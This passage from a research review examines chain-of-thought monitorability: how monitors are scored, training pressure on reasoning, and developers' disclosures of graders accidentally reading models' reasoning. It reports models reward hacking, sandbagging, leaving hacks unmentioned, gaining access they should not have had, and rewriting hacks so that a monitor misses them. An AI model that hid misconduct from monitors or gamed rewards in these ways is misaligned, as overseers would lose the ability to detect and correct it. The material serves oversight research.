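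Adding the informativeness reward kept the monitor's accuracy high on the programming and mathematics tasks. The model gradually stopped hacking on the programming task and never started on the mathematics task. On the Lean task, hacking became less common but did not disappear, and the reward preserved the monitor's accuracy less well. In a separate test on difficult science questions, a model trained with the informativeness reward answered 81.6 percent correctly, compared with 91.4 percent for a model trained on the task reward alone. When the prompt described how the informativeness reward worked, the two scores were 90.0 and 89.8 percent, so it is hard to say whether the reward reduces accuracy.

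None of these experiments compares a reward for clarity alone with a penalty for admissions alone. In the three tasks where they measured hacking, Anwar and colleagues always combined the informativeness reward with the monitor penalty, and a reward for predictive reasoning is not quite a reward for clarity. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that training for listener agreement made models slightly more open about hints, but they did not train a model with a penalty for admissions. A direct test would train the same model on the same exploitable task with the outcome reward alone, with a clarity reward added, and with a penalty for admissions added. It would use a hidden test to measure hacking in each case and count how many of the hacks the model revealed in its reasoning.

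## Measurements of how readable current models' reasoning is

The experiments on training pressure changed a model's reward and measured what happened to its reasoning. Other researchers have measured the reasoning of models that developers had already trained. Comparing these models can show whether the more accurate ones tend to write reasoning that is easier or harder to follow. It can't show what would happen if a developer trained one of them to be more readable, because the models also differ in size, training data, rewards and how long they reason. If the most accurate of ten models is also the hardest to follow, the reason may be that making reasoning more readable lowers accuracy, or that the model's developer used better data and also rewarded short reasoning.

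### How OpenAI scores monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that measure how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behavior. They are of three types:

- In *intervention* evaluations, the researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint that points to one answer. The monitor has to detect whether the change affected what the model did.
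- In *process* evaluations, the model solves problems that have only a few possible solution paths, which experts have listed. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In *outcome-property* evaluations, the researchers can measure some property of the output directly, such as whether a program cheated on its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

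The score combines two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

For example, suppose a model cheats on 100 attempts and is honest on another 100. A monitor flags 80 of the cheats and 10 of the honest attempts. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Flagging attempts by coin toss scores 0.25 on average, so a score near 0.25 means that what the monitor read didn't help it tell cheats from honest attempts.

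The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, which makes it easier to compare models that cheat at different rates. But it is a poor guide to how useful the monitor's warnings would be in practice. If only 100 of 10,000 attempts were cheats, the same monitor would flag 80 cheats and 990 honest attempts. A reviewer would have to examine about 13 flagged attempts to find one cheat.

Papers that reuse these evaluations don't all score them the same way. For outcome-property evaluations, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports the square root of the product, so a score of 0.72 would become 0.85. For process evaluations, it reports only the true positive rate, so a monitor that always reported seeing the expected steps would get a perfect score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) multiplies the two rates for intervention evaluations, but counts true negatives only in runs with the intervention.

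Intervention evaluations need an extra calculation because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any particular answer. A model might give the suggested answer 20 percent of the time without the hint and 80 percent of the time with it. About a quarter of the suggested answers given with the hint would probably have come anyway, so the hint accounts for the other three quarters. The monitor gets full credit for true positives if it detects the hint's influence in at least three quarters of the suggested answers given with the hint.

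### Reasoning length, reinforcement learning and follow-up questions

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models, including some from other developers, fairly easy to monitor. One exception was Scruples, where monitorability was very low. Scruples tests whether a monitor can detect that a model is adjusting its answer to please the user.

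Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. This finding doesn't depend only on comparisons between models, because the researchers could vary the reasoning effort of a single model. However, a model that reasons for longer may reach a different answer, so the extra text can't be treated as a better presentation of the same solution.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. The runs did not reward or penalize the content of the reasoning, but there were still reasons to expect a decline. Limits on length encourage a model to write less, and a model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in a low reward. Two runs are too few to rule out a decline in larger ones.

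In one test of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), the score did appear to fall late in a run. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the fall to statistical noise. The original method sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and kept every problem on which the target behavior was more common with it. Even if an intervention has no effect, chance produces such a difference nearly half the time. If a model gave the suggested answer 11 times with a useless hint and 8 times without it, the method would attribute 3 of the 11 answers to the hint and penalize the monitor for missing an influence that didn't exist.

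The corrected method uses 18 of the 30 samples to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10 percent of the problems passed this test, so the researchers no longer report a score for those steps. By then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was little for its reasoning to reveal. OpenAI expects this difficulty to become more common as models misbehave less in tests.

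The finding that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability may not hold for newer models. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability might depend on how developers trained models at the time. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it is substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6, though OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

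A developer can also ask the model questions after it has answered, such as whether it used the hint in a meaningful way. The original prompt, reasoning and answer stay in view, and the monitor reads what the model writes in response. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and asking repeatedly helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the model's reply without the new reasoning that preceded it. The models were therefore less open with the user than in their reasoning, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also found.

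Unlike longer reasoning before the answer, follow-up questions can't change the solution, because the model has already given it. They require extra computation only for the answers that someone wants to inspect. A model could still invent an explanation of its behavior afterwards. But the evaluations compare the monitor's prediction with a separate measure of the behavior, so an invented explanation would improve the score only if it led the monitor to the right conclusion.

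The overseer can also use more computation. Larger monitors generally made better predictions, and reasoning monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped more when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and outputs, which is encouraging for a weak overseer that is able to read carefully.

### Two meanings of the monitorability tax

Larger models do more computation for each word they write, so they can do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it down. To test whether this makes them harder to monitor, OpenAI trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared how easy they were to monitor at the same level of capability.

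In general, a developer who planned to run a large model with little reasoning could instead run a smaller one with more reasoning, which could reach similar capability and was easier to monitor. The following invented numbers show what the developer would give up.

| Model | Computation per answer | Problems solved out of 100 | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, short reasoning | 1 | 72 | 0.50 |
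| Large, longer reasoning | 3 | 78 | 0.60 |
| Small, long reasoning | 3 | 75 | 0.75 |

The small model uses three times as much computation as the first option. It uses the same amount as the second but solves three fewer problems. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* for both the extra computation and the lost capability.

Baker and colleagues had earlier used the term differently, for what a developer gives up by not optimizing the model's reasoning directly. A developer could incur both taxes by choosing a smaller model and not optimizing its reasoning directly. Both are separate from the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured.

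Choosing the smaller model replaces the solver, so the solutions may change even if the average score doesn't. Two models that each solve 75 of 100 problems could have as few as 50 solved problems in common. On coding problems, both could pass the tests with programs that differ in speed or in how they handle unusual inputs. OpenAI matched the models by their average pass rate on three benchmarks, which doesn't measure these differences. A translator like the one Kim and Lee trained keeps the solver's answer but, unlike switching models, can lose evidence of how the solver reached it.

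The size of the tax is also uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one noticeably departed from the trend among the others. The capability benchmarks resembled the training tasks, so the smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison leaves out waiting time, which matters if a small model has to write a very long chain of thought before it answers.

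### Reasoning that weaker models can continue

A much weaker monitor may be unable to follow text that gets a high monitorability score with a capable monitor. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this more directly, using 84,396 chains of thought, one from each of 12 open models for each of 7,033 problems. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), LSAT (logic puzzles from law school admissions tests) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

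They then gave two small models, with about 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, the opening part of a chain of thought and had them continue it to an answer. They repeated this, making the opening three sentences longer each time. The main score, which they call *first-order transfer utility*, is the small models' accuracy averaged over all these openings. For example, if a small model is right 30, 60, 80 and 90 percent of the time after reading each successive quarter of the reasoning, the score is 65 percent. If its accuracy is 10, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the score is 32.5 percent, even though its accuracy after reading the full text is the same.

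A model could score highly by stating the answer in its first sentence, so the researchers also measured how evenly the weak models' first correct answers were spread through the text. When they used only openings that ended before the correct answer first appeared, the ranking of the 12 models stayed similar.

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer scores, with a correlation of −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent relationship. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81 percent, ranked 11th on transfer, while OpenReasoning-32B, at 58 percent, ranked second. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, and Gemma-3-12B, the least accurate, ranked only seventh. Calculating the correlation from the 12 models' overall ranks alone gives about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. High accuracy therefore doesn't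 guarantee reasoning that weaker models can use, but these results don't establish a general trade-off between the two.

Length was more closely related to transfer, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716. Models with short, efficient reasoning may leave out steps that they can do internally but a weaker reader can't. The ranking changed only moderately when the researchers adjusted for length, so length isn't the whole explanation.

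Continuing a correct argument is also a different ability from spotting a false one. To test the second ability, Roytburg and colleagues had weak monitors judge whether chains of thought were correct. Some of the errors were the models' own, and a larger model had planted others. For planted errors, the table shows how closely a model's transfer score was related to the *precision* of the 3.8-billion-parameter monitor, which is the share of the chains it flagged that were wrong.

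| Task | Correlation with precision | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| LSAT | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 0.77 | −0.09 |

On MATH, monitors caught more of the errors when the transfer score was higher. On LSAT, they raised fewer false alarms when the score was higher but didn't catch more errors, so the score predicted completeness better than soundness. On GPQA, the apparent relationship disappeared after adjusting for length, and it was negative for the models' own errors. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts, which clearer reasoning can't supply.

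Natural errors were also harder to catch than planted ones. The small monitor's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of errors caught, fell from 0.83 on planted errors in GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics to 0.47 on the model's own errors. For DeepSeek-R1, which had a higher transfer score, the monitor's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. The natural errors came from problems that most of the models got wrong, so the difficulty of those problems may explain part of the drop.

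Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show that raising a model's transfer score would make it easier to monitor. They also found almost no relationship between transfer scores and the ratings that three existing reward models gave to correct reasoning. Training with those reward models would therefore do little to encourage reasoning that weaker models can continue, and some accurate models may score low only because nobody had trained them for it. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained models to produce reasoning that others could continue, accuracy fell at first, but training the answers separately recovered most of the loss.

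In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave models extra training that made their reasoning more informative about their output. This restored most or all of the monitorability that three models had lost, and it also made models whose monitorability was intact easier to monitor. The experiment provides causal evidence that training can change monitorability, which a comparison of 12 finished models could not.

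### Illegible reasoning before a clear answer

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that three of 14 models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, could produce chains of thought too garbled to follow, even when the final answer was clear. Their reasoning often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to be less legible, and harder questions led to less legible reasoning.

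The garbled text would matter less to someone who only needs the solution if it had no effect on the answer. Jose tested whether it has an effect by cutting the reasoning off once it passed a threshold of illegibility and having the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53 percent, which suggests that the removed text helped. But the cut also removed any legible working that came later, and it left the model with less reasoning overall.

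The results for R1 depended on which company ran the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code and the same 100 science questions but a different hosting provider. GPT-4o again rated the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and no chain of thought scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of the originals had scored 7 or more. Accuracy rose from 36.6 to 40.5 percent. Most likely, the first provider had set up the model incorrectly.

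The rerun also cast doubt on how useful the garbled text had been. On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of the new provider's. In a comment on the rerun, Jose agreed that a faulty setup had affected the results and that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims. Jose thought the Qwen results were probably less sensitive to the provider, but was not confident.

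Jose and nostalgebraist were partly answering different questions. Cutting off the reasoning compares garbled text with no further text, while changing the provider compares garbled text with legible text. Garbled reasoning could be better than no further reasoning but worse than legible reasoning. The provider comparison is also flawed because a faulty server could garble the reasoning and independently cause wrong answers. Jose had also generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions on the same model and found little overall relationship between legibility and correctness. More legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others.

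That result gives no sign of a general legibility tax, but it doesn't rule one out for particular problems. Choosing the more legible of several attempts also differs from training a model to be legible.

### Why the measures disagree

These studies use "legibility" to mean different things. Kirchner and colleagues measured how accurately people could judge whether a solution was correct. Jose used a model to check for text that made no sense. Roytburg and colleagues count reasoning as legible if a weaker model can use it, and they also score it for being short, not repeating itself and not changing direction.

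Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rate legibility and coverage separately from 0 to 4, as Anwar and colleagues did in their experiments on flawed rewards. The rating instructions use examples about a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. A model that writes only that it must compute the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because the text is clear but doesn't explain where the 25 came from. If the question is in English, a complete explanation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

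DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B both score close to the maximum on these ratings. The table gives Emmons and colleagues' ratings as percentages of the maximum, and Roytburg and colleagues' results as ranks among 12 models.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility (Emmons and colleagues) | 99.2 | 99.7 |
| Coverage (Emmons and colleagues) | 98.1 | 96.7 |
| Transfer to weaker models (Roytburg and colleagues) | 3rd | 11th |
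| Shortness (Roytburg and colleagues) | 11th | 4th |
| Lack of repetition (Roytburg and colleagues) | 8th | 1st |

The choice of examples explains some of the disagreement about R1. Emmons and colleagues rated only reasoning that led to a correct answer, because they wanted to know whether successful reasoning was visible. This rule would have excluded 42 of the 60 least legible attempts in Jose's original data for R1, which ended in a wrong answer. It would also hide any drop in readability on problems the model can't solve, where an overseer may most need to find the mistake.

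How readable reasoning is also depends on the reader. Guan and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can skip a fact such as 2 × 2 = 4 without becoming harder to monitor, if the monitor also knows that fact. Emmons and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater, note that the rater's ability determines which steps a model can leave out and still get full marks for coverage. When they switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, R1's legibility rating fell from 99.2 to 97.8 percent, and Qwen3 235B's fell from 97.3 to 93.6 percent. Roytburg and colleagues' readers were much weaker than either rater. GPT-OSS-120B's concise reasoning may be nearly complete for Gemini but still have gaps that a model with 3.8 billion parameters can't fill, so a developer who plans to use a small monitor should test the reasoning on that monitor.

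## Reports from developers' own training runs

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that it had accidentally given a grader access to a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The grader is the program or model that scores each attempt, so anything it can read may affect the reward. The disclosures are best treated as case reports. The OpenAI and Anthropic errors affected models that people went on to use, which makes them more realistic than most experiments. But the companies usually had no otherwise identical run without the error for comparison, and each decided what to measure and publish about its own mistake.

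### A misplaced penalty at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results, which compare the start and end of the run.

| Measure | Change during training |
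|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61 percent |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26 percent |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

These percentages have different bases. The 61 percent is a relative fall in how often certain terms appeared, not a fall in the number of hacks. The last row counts only hacks, so at the end of training the model still mentioned almost two thirds of them. The middle row best indicates whether the model hacked more or less overall, and it suggests an increase.

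If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, from 100 to 126, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The much larger drop in hacking-related terms might mean that the model wrote less about each hack, or that it stopped discussing hacks it had considered and rejected.

In a comparable run, Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, and hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such language. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because hacking often becomes more common during reinforcement learning anyway, as it did in OpenAI's controlled experiment. Without the penalty, the increase might have been larger or smaller than 26 percent.

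### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI discovered its error by scanning earlier runs with a system it had built to detect automatically when training exposed the chain of thought to a grader. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts. The AI safety organization Redwood Research examined a draft of OpenAI's report and published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

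OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. It found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores. OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The company repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

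Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI but pointed out that both tests could miss a small effect. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't read it agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. If a slight prompt change alters 3 percent of verdicts, this comparison can't rule out that reading the reasoning alters 1 percent.

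A small effect could still matter if it always pushed in the same direction. In Redwood's example, the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be about 15 attempts per million. (The review gives 150 per million, apparently an arithmetic error.) Over a long enough run, the model might learn to keep these goals out of its reasoning. The monitorability score would not change if the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

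Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the run was long enough, because the company treats the run's size as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed 1 percent of the affected grader's verdicts, that would involve up to 1.5 billion tokens of training. Redwood thinks this could be more training than in almost any published study of how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

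OpenAI tried to address this concern with experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than the training of any released model, and the amounts of training tested didn't change the properties the researchers measured, including how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this convincing for properties of that kind, but noted that a model might learn to drop a rare admission much faster or more slowly than it learns to sound confident.

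Redwood said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It tentatively estimated a 3 percent chance that the error had led the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. Even then, it expected the chain of thought to reveal most attempts to act harmfully. The main loss would be early evidence that a model had bad goals, and later models trained partly on its outputs might inherit the problem.

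OpenAI staff answered the reviewers' most important questions and revised the report in response, but some of their assurances relied on evidence they did not share. Redwood said the report would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected the results to make itself look good.

### Repeated exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed a larger exposure in its 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from office tasks, graphical computer-use tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score a response by predicting how much a judge would like it.

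The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's review of the OpenAI incident applies the 8 percent figure to all three models, but Anthropic's risk update gives it only for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. It considered it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a relevant test, a model must complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. On a similar internal test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setup.

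In a more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that its exact wording did not carry hidden useful information, but the test can't detect considerations that the reasoning leaves out. None of these results can separate the effect of the error from the effects of greater capability. That would require a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error.

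Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the error as one of several. An earlier, separate error had let graders see the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after noticing the first Opus 4.6 error, so that similar errors couldn't go unnoticed.

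By then, Anthropic had a policy of not training on the chain of thought. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports the model's tests, to clarify that it had continued this practice (Anthropic, 2025). Redwood suspects that many teams were building training tasks separately and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error in the 4.6 models, for example by inspecting 100 random inputs to the graders. If 8 percent of the inputs contained reasoning, a sample that size would miss the problem about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding the earlier error. A better method for rare cases is to alter only the reasoning in many attempts and test whether the reward changes. Redwood thinks that setting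 up a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

Redwood acknowledges that the incidents it criticized may not be typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's argument that its models are safe doesn't depend much on monitoring their reasoning. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping this kind of pressure off its models' reasoning, but OpenAI later disclosed its own error. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

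### Why the effects may differ

Letting a grader see the reasoning puts training pressure on it only if the reasoning affects the score. In the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a reader argued that the error had probably done no harm, because if the reward for an office task depends only on whether the model completed it, the reasoning shouldn't affect the reward. Another commenter replied that a preference model might well penalize a stated intention to cheat, even if it were told to judge only whether the model had completed the task.

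The average penalty for openness per attempt is roughly

share of attempts exposed × share of those that mention misconduct × reward lost by mentioning it

Suppose that in one run the grader reads every attempt, 30 percent of them mention misconduct, and each of those loses 1 point. The average penalty is 0.3 points per attempt. In another run, the grader reads 1.5 percent of attempts, 0.1 percent of those mention misconduct, and each of those again loses 1 point. The average penalty is then 0.000015 points per attempt, or 20,000 times smaller. If the effects simply add up, the second run could apply as much total pressure if it were 20,000 times longer. Redwood uses a similar assumption and knows of no strong evidence against it, but there is little research on this question.

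Google's penalty targeted reward hacking, which its model often discussed, so discussing it openly could directly lower the reward. OpenAI's comparison suggests that its graders mostly ignored the reasoning. Reward code could read the reasoning more often in Anthropic's training than in GPT-5.4 Thinking's, but the effect depends on how much the code used what it could read.

The companies also looked for different effects. Google counted the hacks its model left unmentioned, a nearly direct measure of concealment. OpenAI relied mainly on a score that averages over many kinds of behavior, and Anthropic tested what its model could hide when told to. A change like Google's might not have shown up clearly in the other companies' tests.

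Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think accidental grading is the main reason. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, and sometimes reason in the output, which graders are supposed to read. Training on outputs could then change the reasoning too, as in the experiments by Drori and colleagues.

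Models can also inherit habits from their predecessors. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this lineage goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could therefore stop grading the chain of thought and still train a model that has learned to leave things out of it.

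### What developers now refuse to grade

All three companies now try to avoid penalizing misconduct in the chain of thought. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses Google's accidental run to explain why the company doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Since 2025, OpenAI has advised against strong direct pressure on the reasoning of the most capable models, and its automatic scans are meant to catch accidental pressure.

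Anthropic says it does not train against any monitor that reads a model's reasoning or internal activations. For Mythos Preview, it lists one exception besides the technical error. Filters that could read the reasoning had screened some transcripts from earlier models before Mythos Preview learned to imitate them. This screening can affect which kinds of reasoning Mythos Preview learns, even though it doesn't reward or penalize the model's own reasoning.

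Anthropic also avoids training directly against the monitors that look for reward hacking during training, because doing so would give a model many chances to find what the monitors miss. In a test that illustrates this risk, Anthropic took transcripts of hacks that its monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. With a single attempt, the model could not get any of the hacks below the threshold for a severe warning. When it had up to 50 edits and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40 percent of them below the threshold.

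Developers can still penalize bad actions, and Anthropic describes one way to reduce the incentive to hide them. After early versions of Mythos Preview took actions such as gaining access they should not have had, the company added training tasks that penalized this behavior and gave no reward for completing the work. A model gains nothing by misbehaving secretly in these tasks, whereas the agent in the OpenAI experiment could still earn the full reward by cheating without saying so. This approach works for training against particular kinds of misconduct, but developers also have to reward completed work somewhere in training.

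Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a November report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects recent warnings from all three companies. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models could. Google found Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation, but harder to monitor than that of past models. Press reports have attributed Astra's change to a design that lets it do more reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. If the reports are right, a rule about grading could not have prevented the change.

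Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked. OpenAI reported a substantial increase for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic a slight one for Claude Mythos 5.1. Google said that Gemini 4 Argon was no better at this than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for reasoning length. This is only weakly reassuring, because Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, which did not exist when Google released that model. A model would probably need this ability to deceive a monitor deliberately, though a model that has it won't necessarily use it that way.

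### A proposal for standard disclosures

The companies' statements are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators with each major model. They chose these from 21 candidates, which they scored on how informative each would be and how easily developers could measure and adopt it and outsiders could verify it.

| Indicator | What developers would provide | Current practice |
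|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Limited access under agreed terms |
| Naturalness | Average legibility from 0 to 4 on tasks the model solves | All three report on legibility, Google on this scale |
| Faithfulness | Several tests of whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation | No company reports a full set |
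| Detection | Share of harmful behavior that the monitor misses | All three report results from different tests |
| Uplift | Improvement from reading the reasoning as well as the actions | All three report results from different tests |

At least one of the three companies has reported on each indicator, but none has reported on all five. Davies and Bearman ask first for access to the reasoning because outsiders can't verify the other results without it. Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since competitors could train models on the raw text, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Still, in a pilot assessment in early 2026, developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

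Davies and Bearman hope that reporting will hurt a company's reputation if it lets monitorability decline, and will reassure each company that its competitors are also making sacrifices to preserve it. They acknowledge that GPT-6 Astra is a discouraging example. OpenAI disclosed the decline and faced considerable criticism, but released the model anyway.

Like the ratings by Emmons and colleagues, the naturalness indicator is weakened by leaving out the reasoning on problems that the model fails to solve. None of the five indicators measures how much of the training exposed the reasoning to a grader. Faithfulness tests before and after training might reveal a large effect like the one in Google's run, but could easily miss the loss of a rare admission like the one in Redwood's example.

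Developers could report the share of attempts affected by the exposure and what the grader was rewarding. In its review of OpenAI's report, Redwood Research suggested another measure. A developer would score the same attempts with and without access to the reasoning, then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the rewards during training. If access changed rewards by 0.002 on average and their standard deviation was 0.2, the result would be 1 percent. Outsiders could then judge how strongly the grader had responded to the reasoning, but to estimate the total pressure they would also need to know roughly how long the training lasted. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company under an agreement, could check the length of training without publishing it.
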